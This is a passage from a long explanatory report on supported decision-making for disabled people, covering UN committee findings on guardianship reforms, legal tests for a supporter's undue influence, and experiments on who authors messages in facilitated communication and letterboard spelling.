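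Reforms that put assistance first have not satisfied the committee either. Belgium changed its law to put assistance before representation, but judges could still select administrators, and the committee had reports that the number of people under guardianship was rising. Austria and Germany reformed their laws but kept elements of substitution. Israel had about 1,500 court-appointed supporters in May 2023, compared with 70,843 guardianship orders the year before. Its courts chose the supporters based on the person's best interests.

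In its 2025 findings on Canada, the committee criticised British Columbia's Mental Health Act because it explicitly overrides supported decision-making rights. The Act deems some patients to have consented to treatment. Even a well-designed representation agreement may therefore lose its effect when the person enters a psychiatric hospital.

The committee adopted its latest findings, on five countries, at the session that ended in August 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). Disability Insider's *UN disability rights committee publishes findings on 5 nations* reports that Slovakia's draft civil code still restricts legal capacity and uses a best-interests standard, and that Chile continues to regard substituted decision-making as protection. Lithuania offers supported decision-making only as a pilot in some regions, while restrictions on legal capacity affect thousands of people. The committee warned Lithuania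 that a reformed guardianship system must not reproduce the old one.

The committee has not yet assessed the two newest designs compared here. Its last findings on Spain date from 2019, before the reform, and its review of Ireland is still in progress. Andorra's case is a fair indication of what Spain can expect, because Andorra also recognised everyone's legal capacity, abolished guardianship and kept a curator whom a judge can impose. In 2023 the committee asked Andorra to review those provisions and end restrictions based on impairment. The committee would almost certainly reject Ireland's court-appointed representative as well, since the appointment depends on a finding of incapacity.

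Under the committee's corrected definition, any law that removes capacity or lets others impose a decision-maker is a substitute regime, so most of the verdicts follow from reading the statute. They show that governments have been unwilling to give up the power to override people's decisions, but they don't show that the line between support and substitution is impossible to draw, since the committee draws it each time. The finding on Georgia is more troubling for defenders of support because it concerns people who were officially receiving support rather than substitution.

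### What a legal label can settle

Some statutes assign authority more clearly than others. Under Ireland's tiered system, a landlord can tell whose signature to ask for. British Columbia uses a single role for both helping and deciding, so a stranger cannot tell from the document which of the two the representative is doing at a given time.

A statute can also settle who bears a loss. Texas makes a disloyal supporter answerable to the person they support, while North Dakota protects a supporter who is merely careless. In Spain, if someone with court-ordered support signs a contract without using that support, a court can later annul the contract, on the prevailing reading even if the person understood what they were signing. A careful seller will therefore want the curator present, which gives a curator who was meant only to assist something close to the Irish veto, without the limit that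 Irish law places on it.

These legal distinctions do not settle who authored a decision, because Ellen may have more influence over a decision that is legally her representative's than over one that is legally her own. An Irish representative who does the job well finds out what Ellen wants and helps her communicate it, while a Texas supporter may mention only one option.

Legislators can make it more likely that a decision is the person's own. They can bar people with a conflict of interest from acting as supporters, as Ireland does with employees of the service where the person lives, or require someone independent to see the person alone. But if Ellen signs an agreement in front of two witnesses and later signs a lease, these documents establish only that she had the authority to take the room. To find out whether the choice was hers, a court would have to ask what her sister told her,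 what her sister left out, and whether Ellen could have learned it from anyone else.

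## When a supporter's influence is undue

Courts have long used the doctrine of undue influence to examine whose choice a decision was. A judge can set aside a contract or the gift of a house because of how another person influenced it, even if the person who made it had every right to do so. That person keeps their legal capacity, so a court could in principle use the doctrine to deal with a supporter who has taken over, without appointing a guardian.

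Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, sets out six models of what makes influence undue. Most places have not yet chosen between them. Alberta lets others refuse to recognise a supported decision if they reasonably believe the supporter exercised undue influence, but Craigie knew of no case exploring what the phrase means there.

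The models give different results for cases like Colin and Ruth's. Colin has an intellectual disability, and his sister Ruth has supported him for ten years. She is devoted to him, tells him the truth, never loses her temper and gains nothing from his decisions. She explains his options and says what she would do, and Colin always does it. In the spring he wanted to spend his savings on a holiday riding steam trains in Wales. Ruth thought he should keep the money in case his boiler failed, and he has kept it.

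### Fear, threats and deception

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities treats influence as undue when the interaction between supporter and supported person shows signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. Craigie calls this a "modes of influence" model, because a challenger has to show that the supporter used one of a few methods. She finds the same approach in a Scottish good practice guide, which describes a young woman with a mild learning disability whose new friends say she can stay in their group only if she gets several large tattoos. The cost would leave her short of money for bills. The guide recommends checking that she has heard all the options and had time to think.

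Ruth passes this test easily, since Colin isn't afraid of her and she has not lied to him. Craigie says the definition is narrow because it covers only certain methods, and because those methods tend to involve wrongdoing by the supporter and likely harm to the person. A well-meaning supporter can dominate someone without either. None of Ruth's conversations with Colin is objectionable on its own, and keeping his savings does him no obvious harm. The worry is that in ten years Colin has never made a decision that Ruth disagreed with. Broadening the definition of "manipulation" would not help much, because she tells him openly what she thinks and why.

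The narrow definition does have a purpose, because any ground for setting aside a supported decision is also a ground for refusing to honour it. The committee insists that protection must respect the right to take risks and make mistakes. If a bank could ignore Colin's decision whenever his sister had persuaded him, he would have little legal capacity left.

### Support without influence

One rule that would cover Ruth's case would forbid supporters to influence decisions at all. Scope, a disability organisation in the Australian state of Victoria, comes close to this in its guidance. It tells support workers to stay neutral, and to find someone else to give the support if they can't avoid influencing the person. Under a full ban, Ruth could only have told Colin what a boiler costs.

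Craigie objects that nobody would want a friend who only informs and records. If you asked a friend to help you decide about contraception or a personal loan, she would do a poor job if she just handed you the leaflets, asked what you wanted and wrote down the answer. A better friend would ask how you would manage the repayments if you lost your job. A supporter who only informs and records therefore gives a disabled person less help than anyone else would expect, but one who challenges the person may steer them. People First, a Scottish advocacy organisation, accepts the risk of steering and says that good support "will challenge the individual".

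The dilemma is harder when someone's memory or planning is impaired, because a strictly neutral supporter then withholds the help that person most needs. Craigie considers two replies. Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake question how much such impairments affect decision-making. Others regard the impairments as part of a person's individuality, which supporters should recognise rather than try to correct. Neither reply works well for someone who has forgotten the loan they took out last month and would be grateful for a reminder.

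Legislators can avoid part of the dilemma, because the law need not treat every failure of good support as undue influence. Craigie cites Ryan Morgan and James Devenney, who found a similar gap between good practice and the legal threshold in medicine. Under professional guidance, doctors should not put any pressure on patients, but under English law a patient's consent can be valid despite considerable pressure. Morgan and Devenney think this gap is a problem, but it may be useful in rules for supporters. Legislators could use a code of practice to ask Ruth to hold back her opinion, without letting a court cancel what Colin decides after hearing it.

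### Led but not driven

In disputes over wills and contracts, English courts look at the effect of the influence and largely ignore the method. The classic statement comes from *Hall v Hall*, a nineteenth-century dispute over a will. The judge allowed persuasion and appeals to affection or gratitude, but not pressure that would "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment". The person making the will "may be led but not driven". A challenger therefore has to show that someone overpowered that person's volition. In a later case, another judge pointed out that merely talking to a weak and ill person may tire them into agreeing for the sake of quiet.

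Under this model, even a sincere person can exert undue influence. In *Re T*, a pregnant woman who had given up her mother's faith as a Jehovah's Witness refused blood products after spending time alone with her mother. The Court of Appeal found undue influence, although, as Craigie observes, the mother presumably believed what she said. Lord Donaldson told doctors to ask whether a patient really means a refusal or is "merely saying it for a quiet life".

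Ruth led Colin if the argument about the boiler convinced him, but drove him if he gave up the trains to end the discussion. He may, however, simply do whatever she says without thinking about the boiler. In that case she has not convinced his judgment, but she has not overpowered his will either, because he did not resist. The model works best for someone who resists and loses, and after ten years Colin may have stopped resisting.

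A 2017 case, *London Borough of Brent v NB*, suggests that a court would leave his decision alone. In that case, a 22-year-old man with cerebral palsy and a brain injury opposed a residential rehabilitation placement, as did his mother, who said of the two of them, "we are one opinion". The judge accepted that the mother's influence was pervasive but still treated the son's opposition as his own wish, though the judge also found that his disabilities left him without the mental capacity to decide.

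### Decisions that call for an explanation

Under the inference-based model, nobody has to prove what happened in private. Under *Etridge*, the leading House of Lords decision, a challenger must show that the person placed trust and confidence in someone, or was under their sway, and that ordinary motives do not readily explain the transaction. Whoever wants the transaction to stand must then show that the person decided independently. *Daniel v Drew* (2005) describes actual undue influence as somebody doing something to twist the person's mind, and presumed undue influence as more about a failure to make sure that the person had independent advice.

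The case of Bernard Pesticcio and his sister Maureen tested this model. Bernard had been disabled since he caught meningitis as a baby. In February 1998, while living in a nursing home, he gave his house in Cardiff to Maureen, who was looking after their mother there. Nobody accused Maureen of threats or pressure. A solicitor had discussed the gift with Bernard while Maureen was out of the room, though Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* records that the solicitor had become involved at Maureen's request.

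Neuberger (2003), the High Court judge, decided after some hesitation that Bernard had the mental capacity to make the gift. He still set it aside, quoting a textbook: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence." The law does not automatically presume that one sibling has influence over another, but Bernard had given Maureen a power of attorney, let her collect his benefits and trusted her with their mother's care. The house was more than 90% of what he owned. He supposedly gave it away to protect his mother, yet the deed would have allowed Maureen to evict her the same day. Neither this explanation nor the solicitor's advice was enough to uphold the gift.

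Maureen appealed and lost. In *Niersmans v Pesticcio* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that judges intervene as a matter of public policy, to stop a relationship of trust from working to the disadvantage of the person who trusted, rather than because the defendant behaved dishonestly or wrongly. In *Undue Influence*, a message to a lawyers' discussion group on the day of the judgment, Neyers (2004) asked why a court should intervene if nobody did wrong, and why anyone should have to look out for another person's interests. Those are fair questions about a neighbour who receives a generous present, but a supporter has accepted a role in which someone relies on her, so it is reasonable to expect her to make sure that he can also decide without her.

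The presumption did not establish whose idea the gift was. Neuberger thought that Bernard's mother "called the shots" and was keen for him to give Maureen the house, but no one had alleged undue influence by the mother. The gift failed because of Bernard's relationship with Maureen, regardless of who first suggested it.

Craigie thinks that support relationships involve trust and dependence almost by definition. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the decision calls for an explanation. Colin giving Ruth his flat would call for one, but few people would ask why he had kept his savings, so the model misses a supporter who always steers him towards the sensible option. Craigie also warns that he might need independent advice before a risky decision could safely stand, which fits poorly with the right to make mistakes that the committee recognises.

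Under current English law, anyone who claims that a will resulted from undue influence has to prove it. The Law Commission's *recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* (2025) would let courts infer undue influence from evidence that gives reasonable grounds for suspicion. *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (Rose, 2026) reports the government's strongest indication yet that it plans to modernise the law of wills.

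### Influence as a lack of capacity

Some English judges have dealt with influence through the test for mental capacity. In *A Local Authority v Mrs A and Mr A* (2010), a married woman of 29 with a learning disability had stopped using contraception. The judge found that she understood the relevant information but lacked capacity to decide because pressure from her husband had left her unable to weigh it. Under this approach, a challenger has to show that someone's influence left the person without one of the abilities that the Mental Capacity Act requires.

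Ariyo, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Interpersonal influences on decision-making capacity*, studied how courts in England and Wales discuss such influence. They screened 152 judgments published up to November 2019 and kept the 20 that considered whether a named person's influence had impaired someone's decision-making. Half concerned people with intellectual disabilities. Two researchers sorted 54 statements by judges, lawyers and expert witnesses into types, some of which overlapped.

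| How the influence was said to cause a problem | Statements | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The person could not keep an independent view or a free will | 15 | 8 |
| It narrowed what the person could consider or imagine | 12 | 7 |
| The person valued the relationship heavily or depended on it | 12 | 9 |
| The person tended to go along with anyone | 6 | 5 |
| The person denied facts about the influencer or the relationship | 6 | 3 |

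Twenty-four of the statements were arguments that the person lacked capacity, and only five were arguments that they had it. When a statement linked influence to a particular ability, it was usually the ability to use or weigh information.

Courts have reached different conclusions about whether loyalty to relatives undermines a person's decisions. A psychiatrist persuaded one court that an 82-year-old woman with dementia could not revoke a power of attorney because her loyalty to her relatives distorted her thinking. In another case, a man with a brain injury said he perhaps gave more weight to his wife's wishes, but called this "only normal, as she is my wife". The judge agreed that close relatives naturally influence each other, and did not intervene. Ariyo and colleagues think the courts still have to show how they distinguish such cases. Colin's trust in Ruth could be seen as distorting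 his thinking or as a normal part of a close relationship.

Since a Court of Appeal ruling in 2013, judges have also had to find that an impairment of the mind or brain caused the inability to decide. They have generally tried to separate the effect of the impairment from that of the influence, but the separation is often artificial. One judge said that coercion had affected a woman so strongly only because of her learning disability, and that the two existed together. Singapore's Court of Appeal, which applies effectively the same statute, allows judges to consider both causes jointly.

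The study covers only published judgments, which tend to involve more complex disputes. The courts in the sample did not describe professionals as problematic influences. Ariyo and colleagues suggest this may be because professionals bring most of the cases. A social worker whose client always takes her advice would therefore be unlikely to appear in the sample.

An assessor applying this model to Colin would ask whether he can seriously consider going against Ruth. If his disability prevents that, he lacks capacity for the decision, and someone else may make it in his best interests. Colin and Ruth would then both lose control of his savings. Craigie also objects that the model treats a problem between two people as a defect in one of them, which would be an odd way to describe someone with an abusive partner. In the Brent case, the judge at least delayed her ruling so that mother and son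 could have family therapy, but there was no notable improvement after four sessions.

### Adults whom judges consider vulnerable

The High Court can also protect adults who pass the capacity test, using a power called its inherent jurisdiction. The challenger must show that the adult is vulnerable and that someone has overborne their will. In *Re L*, the court protected an elderly couple from a son whose behaviour was reportedly threatening and controlling.

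In a 2019 case, Mr Meyers, a blind man of 97, wanted to live with his son, in whose care he had become dangerously malnourished. The judge had no evidence that the son had forced him to do anything, but still found that the son's influence was "malign in its effect if not its intention" and kept the father from making a truly informed decision. The judge allowed Mr Meyers to go home but barred his son from living there with him.

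Ruth's good intentions would not protect her under this model. However, the High Court is unlikely to intervene over a holiday that Colin did not book, because danger to life was a major factor in the Meyers case. The remedy is also severe, since a judge can stop a man who has mental capacity from living with the person he chose, and no statute limits that power. Craigie doubts that the idea of vulnerability adds anything useful, since the overborne-will test already covers a person's health and relationships. She fears it would encourage courts to assume that disabled people are easily led.

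### Whether Colin can argue back

Craigie's own proposal starts from the code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act. The code warns people who help with decisions against being overbearing and against "seeking to influence the person's decision". Taken literally, that would rule out most support. To give it a workable meaning, she adapts the idea of discursive control from Philip Pettit, whose theory of non-domination also underlies McCarthy and Howard's account. On this model, a supporter's influence is undue if it limits either of two things:

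- the person's ability to respond to features that the options already had before the supporter became involved;
- the discussion that the two of them can have about those features.

Ruth may therefore tell Colin that his boiler is twenty years old, ask what he would do without heating, and remind him how much he enjoyed his last trip. She may not add a reason of her own, such as "I'd be so disappointed in you". Even "if I were you" could be too much if he hasn't asked for her advice. Her influence is acceptable if Colin says "but I want to go" and they carry on talking about trains and boilers, even if he ends up agreeing with her. But it is undue, however kind she is, if he drops the subject because he has learned that she goes quiet when he disagrees.

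This is the only one of the six models under which we could readily fault Ruth over the savings without finding that she behaved badly, that Colin came to harm, or that something is wrong with his mind. It also partly resolves the dilemma about support, because it allows her to challenge Colin about the options themselves.

It has difficulties too. Some of Ruth's feelings are features of the options. If the boiler fails, Colin will be sleeping on her sofa, and she is entitled to mention that. The exception for invited advice is also a problem, because people who depend on a supporter are likely to ask for her opinion on everything. And an outsider who hears no disagreement can't tell whether Colin agrees with Ruth or feels unable to argue.

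### The cost of catching a sincere supporter

Craigie considers three of the models potentially suitable for support relationships: the overborne will, the inference from the situation and discursive control. Under the first, even a sincere supporter's influence is undue if the person gave in without being convinced, and under the second, it is undue if the result looks bad for the person. Under discursive control, it can be undue even when the person accepts the advice willingly and it turns out well, so this model best fits a takeover like Ruth's.

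This test is also the most intrusive to apply. A court can examine the gift of a house by reading the deed and asking who advised the donor. To find out whether Colin can argue with Ruth, someone has to learn how they talk at home, probably over months and partly by speaking to Colin alone. If an official could then cancel Colin's decisions, he would need that person's approval too. Craigie accepts that her model may allow too many challenges to supported decisions, and asks whether the supporter or the state is the greater threat to a disabled person's freedom.

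Cancelling decisions would not help Colin much anyway. He has signed nothing that a court could set aside, and if a judge told him to reconsider the trains, he would probably ask Ruth. Discursive control is therefore more useful for training supporters and reviewing their work than for overturning decisions. For gifts, loans and other transactions that could ruin someone, the inference-based model is a better basis for legal challenges, because it mainly requires the supporter to arrange independent advice beforehand. For the holiday, it may be enough for a friend to go through the brochure with Colin when Ruth is out.

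## Experiments on who authors a supported person's message or choice

People can be sincerely wrong about where a decision came from. If asked, Colin would probably say that keeping his savings was his own decision, and Ruth would agree, but both could be mistaken. In controlled experiments, helpers have composed a disabled person's messages without realising it, and people choosing for themselves have defended choices they did not make.

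### A steady hand at the keyboard

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of a person with little or no speech while that person types or points to letters. Rosemary Crossley, an Australian teacher, devised the technique for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that impede communication. Facilitators were trained to steady the hand and pull it back after each letter, but not to influence which letter came next. With this help, people who had never spoken appeared to type whole sentences and even long reports.

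The facilitator appears to provide ideal support, without offering opinions or framing the options. The disabled person could gain far more control over her life if the words are her own, for example by objecting to a medication or asking to move house. But if the words are the facilitator's, the facilitator is making those requests in her name.

Researchers can find out which by controlling what each of the two people knows. The usual method is a message-passing test:

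1. The researcher puts up a screen so that neither person can see the other's pictures.
2. The disabled person sees a picture, for example of a key.
3. The facilitator sees the same picture, a different one such as a cup, or nothing.
4. With the facilitator's help, the disabled person types the name of what she saw.
5. Judges compare the typed word with the pictures.

If the disabled person sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup, the information came from the disabled person if the pair types "key" and from the facilitator if they type "cup". Any other word is harder to interpret, since the disabled person may have misunderstood the task. When both see the key, a correct answer could have come from either of them, but it shows that the pair can perform the task under test conditions.

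Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues published one of the first such studies in the United States in 1993. They worked at a centre for people with developmental disabilities in Schenectady, New York, and expected to show that the typing was genuine. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an article on a website critical of the technique, describes the study. The nine facilitators believed firmly in the method. With their help, all twelve autistic participants had apparently typed whole words, and nine had reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The researchers used pictures of everyday objects, kept the sessions short and allowed breaks.

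In 180 trials, judges found no clear correct response to the participant's picture. Some of the typing was unintelligible, some named what the facilitator had seen, and some consisted of correctly spelled words unrelated to the participant's picture. The facilitators were devastated. Before the study, all the participants had typed their agreement to take part, with their facilitators' help. The researchers had also obtained permission from parents, guardians or a committee, which mattered because the results cast doubt on whether the participants had written those agreements themselves.

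In 1992 lawyers asked Howard Shane, a specialist in communication aids, to test the typing of Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old autistic girl whose typed messages accused her father and brother of sexual abuse. According to the Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, Wheaton and her facilitator named an object correctly only when the facilitator had seen it.

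Later reviewers found the same pattern across the experiments. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review for an international society of communication specialists, judged authorship only on controlled experiments and reported "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues updated that search in 2018 in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*. They screened 134 papers and found no new test of authorship. Three interview studies had treated typed messages as the disabled people's own words without checking who wrote them. The update adds to the case against the technique only by showing that its supporters had still not produced a successful test.

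*Controlled Studies*, a list that critics compiled, includes three exceptions, studies from 1993 to 1995 in which two of seven, two of eight and three of eighteen people may have conveyed some information. The compilers call these results questionable or note that other explanations were possible. A few users may have contributed something, but far less than the fluent conversations that families believed they were having.

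### How a helper writes without knowing it

Hundreds of facilitators have reported that the words came from the person they were helping, and they were probably not all lying. In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow tried to reproduce the mistake with students in five experiments. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to small movements by his trainer. The trainer denied making these movements even after investigators had explained them to him.

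Wegner and colleagues divided the mistake into two parts. A helper produces an answer from her own knowledge, and then she credits it to somebody else. To study the first part, they asked students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. Some were easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and some were obscure. A student who really answered at random would get about half of each kind right.

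To study whom people credit for answers, they told students about facilitated communication and gave each a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. In the basic version, the student rested two fingers on the "yes" and "no" keys, and the partner's fingers lay on top. The student had to sense which key the partner wanted to press. Both wore headphones, but the partner heard only question numbers and prompts, so the partner could not have contributed to any correct answer.

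| Experiment | The student's task | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Share of influence credited to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer at random | 82% | 54% | No partner |
| 2 | Answer at random, with a $50 prize for some | 65% | 54% | No partner |
| 3 | Sense the partner's finger movements | 87% | 60% | 36% |
| 4 | The same, after a film for or against the technique | 82% | 51% | 41% after the favourable film, 24% after the critical one |
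| 5 | Sense the partner's movements, or just empathise without touching | 93% | 55% | 43% with touch, 32% without |

Students who could win a prize for answering randomly were still right as often as the others, but they underestimated how often they had been right. Students who had watched a film debunking facilitated communication still credited about a quarter of the influence to a partner who had heard nothing. Those who had watched a film favourable to it were more likely to report feeling the partner's finger move, or a pulse in it, just before they answered.

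The amount of influence students credited to their partner was unrelated to how many easy questions they got right. A helper's impression that the other person is answering may therefore be a poor guide to how much of her own knowledge she is using. If a facilitator, or Ellen's sister, sincerely insists that the words are not hers, that is a reason not to accuse her of lying, but it is poor evidence about who wrote them.

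The students were only partly confused, on average claiming most of the influence for themselves, whereas real facilitators often credit the disabled person with everything. The students also pressed only two keys and did not compose sentences. Wegner and colleagues suggest that the confusion could grow outside the laboratory because facilitators see sensible words appear on the screen, which strengthens their belief that the disabled person is communicating. Facilitators also describe guessing what someone means to say and typing the first letters to get them started, or finishing a word once they have the gist. Each contribution feels to facilitators like a response to the other person, even when they supply most of the sentence themselves.

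The no-touch part of the fifth experiment is the closest comparison for a supporter who interprets faint signals. Students who only imagined being their partner answered 94% of the easy questions correctly and credited the partner with a third of the influence. When Ellen smiles in the flat, her sister also has to imagine what Ellen is thinking, and she has firm beliefs about where Ellen should live. The analogy is imperfect because the students' questions had known answers, while there is no known answer to what Ellen wants. Still, the experiment suggests that whoever watches Ellen's trial visits should not know how her sister has interpreted the smile.

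### Letterboards and the demand for proof

Newer methods don't involve holding the person's hand. In the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, an assistant holds up a letter board and prompts with words or gestures while an autistic person points to letters. Practitioners argue that many nonspeaking people have language but can't control the movements that speech requires, and that these methods have nothing in common with facilitated communication. The Oman Observer reports that Spelling to Communicate has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries.

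Even without touch, an assistant can influence what a person spells. The critics' article *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?* cites a 1997 study that also recorded visual cues, such as a wavering head or eyes that stopped near the correct answer. In a session described by the Oman Observer, Soma Mukhopadhyay, who created the Rapid Prompting Method, sometimes leaned toward a letter as her client spelled. She and the founder of Spelling to Communicate acknowledge that assistants can steer what people spell.

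In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026) found no adequate published message-passing test of either method, as an earlier review had. They recommend that people stop using the methods until independent studies establish who is writing. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* describes an unpublished case study that found no evidence of authentic communication between a mother and her minimally verbal son. A journal had planned to publish the study in 2018, but the mother withdrew her consent because she believed readers could identify her.

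Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026) objects that Schlosser and colleagues designed their review to come out empty. They excluded studies of eye movements and language, and they predicted in their published plan that they would find few studies or none. This is a fair objection to calling the result a discovery, but it does not supply the missing evidence. Even the critics' own *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free* grants that an empty review shows a lack of evidence, not that a method fails. The case for caution therefore rests on the similarity to facilitated communication, which researchers did test.

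The most substantial evidence on the other side comes from *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020). Nine nonspeaking autistic people, each with more than two years' practice, wore eye-tracking glasses. An assistant read them a text about the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii, asked them roughly 24 questions and held up a letter board without touching them. The participants pointed to about one letter a second, and 94% of their letters fitted the words they were spelling. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, usually about half a second ahead, though individual rates ranged from 32% to 99%. Like fluent typists, they slowed at the start of a new word and were quicker with common pairs of letters.

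Jaswal and colleagues argue that cues from the assistant could hardly explain this. For each letter, the assistant would have to signal one of 26 possibilities, and the participant would have to notice, decode and act on the signal, all within about a second. The results do make it unlikely that participants were passively extending a finger while the assistant moved the board beneath it.

The eye-tracking data are less informative about who chose the words. The speed argument assumes that the assistant gave a new cue for every letter, but the typing patterns suggest that the participants knew a lot about English spelling. Someone who has typed "sunfl" may be able to finish "sunflower" without further help, so an assistant could influence the choice of word with one or two early cues. The assistant also knew the text and the questions, and she sometimes said a word aloud before the participant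 had finished spelling it. Jaswal and colleagues compare this to the help that speaking people give each other in conversation. A stronger study would use the same glasses with an assistant who had not heard the questions.

Proponents reject such tests for several reasons. Jaswal and colleagues point out that speaking children get years of practice in telling adults things the adults do not know. Nonspeaking children get little, and letterboard teaching concentrates on material the assistant knows. An unfamiliar test may also make people anxious. Elizabeth Vosseller, who founded Spelling to Communicate, adds that society used to dismiss deaf people as cognitively impaired and should now "presume competence" in people who do not speak.

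Inexperience and anxiety could well explain a blank or wrong answer, but they are a much weaker explanation when someone shown a key types "cup" and only the facilitator has seen a cup. Critics add that some researchers tested facilitated communication under gentle conditions. *Controlled Studies* describes one experiment in which researchers ended sessions when participants seemed anxious, and another in which eleven people worked with familiar staff in familiar rooms. The facilitators' knowledge still determined the answers. Even if inexperience explains these failures, a patient who can't tell a facilitator something new can't use the board to report where it hurts.

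Another argument comes from people who now type without help. In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing* (Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues, 2026), five researchers and clinicians write that they know such people, some of whom credit the assisted methods for their independence. Mukhopadhyay's son Tito, who learned with a letterboard, went on to write and type alone. Mukhopadhyay says that about 15 of the thousands of people she has trained have done so. Critics dispute individual cases. In *ASHA 2025*, one says that one well-known typer had never used any of these methods, and that she had seen no video of another answering an unrehearsed question alone.

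Someone who does not speak but types alone has shown that they can write. This does not establish who wrote their earlier assisted messages, let alone who writes other people's. A 2024 study by Jaswal and two colleagues found that far more nonspeaking autistic teenagers and adults know the conventions of written English than earlier estimates implied, according to the University of Virginia's *Study Reveals Unexpected Literacy in Autistic People Who Cannot Speak*. But the group says in Jaswal Lab's *Jaswal et al. (2024)* that the study did not try to evaluate the authenticity of assisted spelling.

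Some experienced professionals have changed their minds after watching people spell, and *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance* (Prizant, 2026) describes one such change. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the commentary by Jaswal and Prizant, met letterboard users at a conference and thought there was little or no manipulation, though he called this impression anecdotal. The facilitators in Schenectady had watched more closely and for longer, and they were wrong about who was writing the messages. Amaral considers message passing "a very reasonable strategy", as long as researchers test enough people to find those for whom assisted spelling works. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, is already running blinded tests.

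Dismissing every speller would silence anyone who has learned to write this way, but an assistant could consent to surgery in someone else's name if every message were accepted. Until there are better studies, families can keep using a letterboard for conversation. A surgeon or judge, however, should not treat a spelled message as consent without first checking whether the speller can pass on something the assistant does not know.

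### Defending a choice one did not make

Message-passing tests concern facts a researcher can check, such as who saw the key. Wishes can't be checked this way, so supporters usually ask whether the person accepts the decision and can explain it. Experiments on choice blindness show how misleading that acceptance and explanation can be.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Three times, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at the time in no more than 13% of these cases. Including people who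 said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was about a quarter. Some participants explained their "choice" by features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings.

The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues ran a tasting stall in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps between jams or teas. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), the same group altered people's answers to a questionnaire about moral issues. Of the 160 participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. Before a Swedish general election, voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes to their answers on political questions.

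Researchers outside this group have also reproduced the effect. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces. Most people missed the swap without an interviewer's help, but people noticed it 80% of the time after an interviewer helped them recall in detail how they had chosen. People evidently have some access to how they chose, though they may need help to use it.

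These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they did not make. If Ellen's sister says Ellen picked the group home, and Ellen replies that she likes the big garden, her answer is evidence that she likes the garden but does not establish that she picked the home. The experiments do not show that people have no real preferences, or that nobody would notice moving into the wrong home. Participants had no reason to suspect a trick, and most of the choices mattered little to them. The studies also did not focus on people with cognitive disabilities, whose detection rates could be higher or lower.

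Asking again later may not correct the mistake. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. People became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected if the experimenters had led them to believe they had chosen it. A false report of what Ellen decided could therefore help create the preference it describes. If a later visitor offered her the choice again, her answer could then seem to confirm the report.

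A record made at the time is better protection. Ellen could put a photograph of the flat or the group home in an envelope before she discusses the choice with her sister, and someone else could keep it. If her sister later reports a different choice, that person can ask Ellen whether she changed her mind. This would reveal whether her sister had switched the choice, but not whether she had influenced Ellen before Ellen made it.

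### Aids that a person operates alone

None of this evidence counts against communication aids in general. The failed tests concern methods in which a second person can influence each selection as it happens, with a hand or a glance. Other aids work without that person. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, used a speech generator that responded to twitches of his cheek. The Transmitter's *Analysis finds no evidence for popular autism communication method* explains that such tools need no facilitator and that the main American association of speech and language specialists supports them.

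*Controlled Studies* describes a 1996 follow-up of a person with moderate developmental delays who had seemed to do well with facilitated communication. When researchers retested the person, they could not validate a single facilitated message. The same person answered with complete accuracy by exchanging picture cards, and preferred the cards. Without the facilitator, the person could communicate in a way that others could check. The case also shows why a failed message-passing test should lead to a search for another method rather than to the conclusion that someone has nothing to say.

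Even when a person selects cards independently, others can influence the message, because somebody else usually decides which pictures go on the cards. An aid that composes whole sentences, as some AI systems do, adds another possible author. With a simple set of cards, the problem is at least visible. If Ellen's cards show the flat and the group home but not her parents' house, anyone who looks through them can see that she has no way to ask for it, and can add the missing card.

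## What interviews and pilot programmes show about human supporters

Researchers found out who was writing in facilitated communication by controlling what each person could see. Nobody can do that when Ellen and her sister are choosing between a flat and a group home, so an outsider has to watch them or ask them about it. In *Supported Decision-Making: A Viable Alternative to Guardianship?*, Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013) looked for studies of this kind and found almost none. They could not identify any research on what happens in supporters' conversations with the people they help, or on the quality of the resulting decisions.

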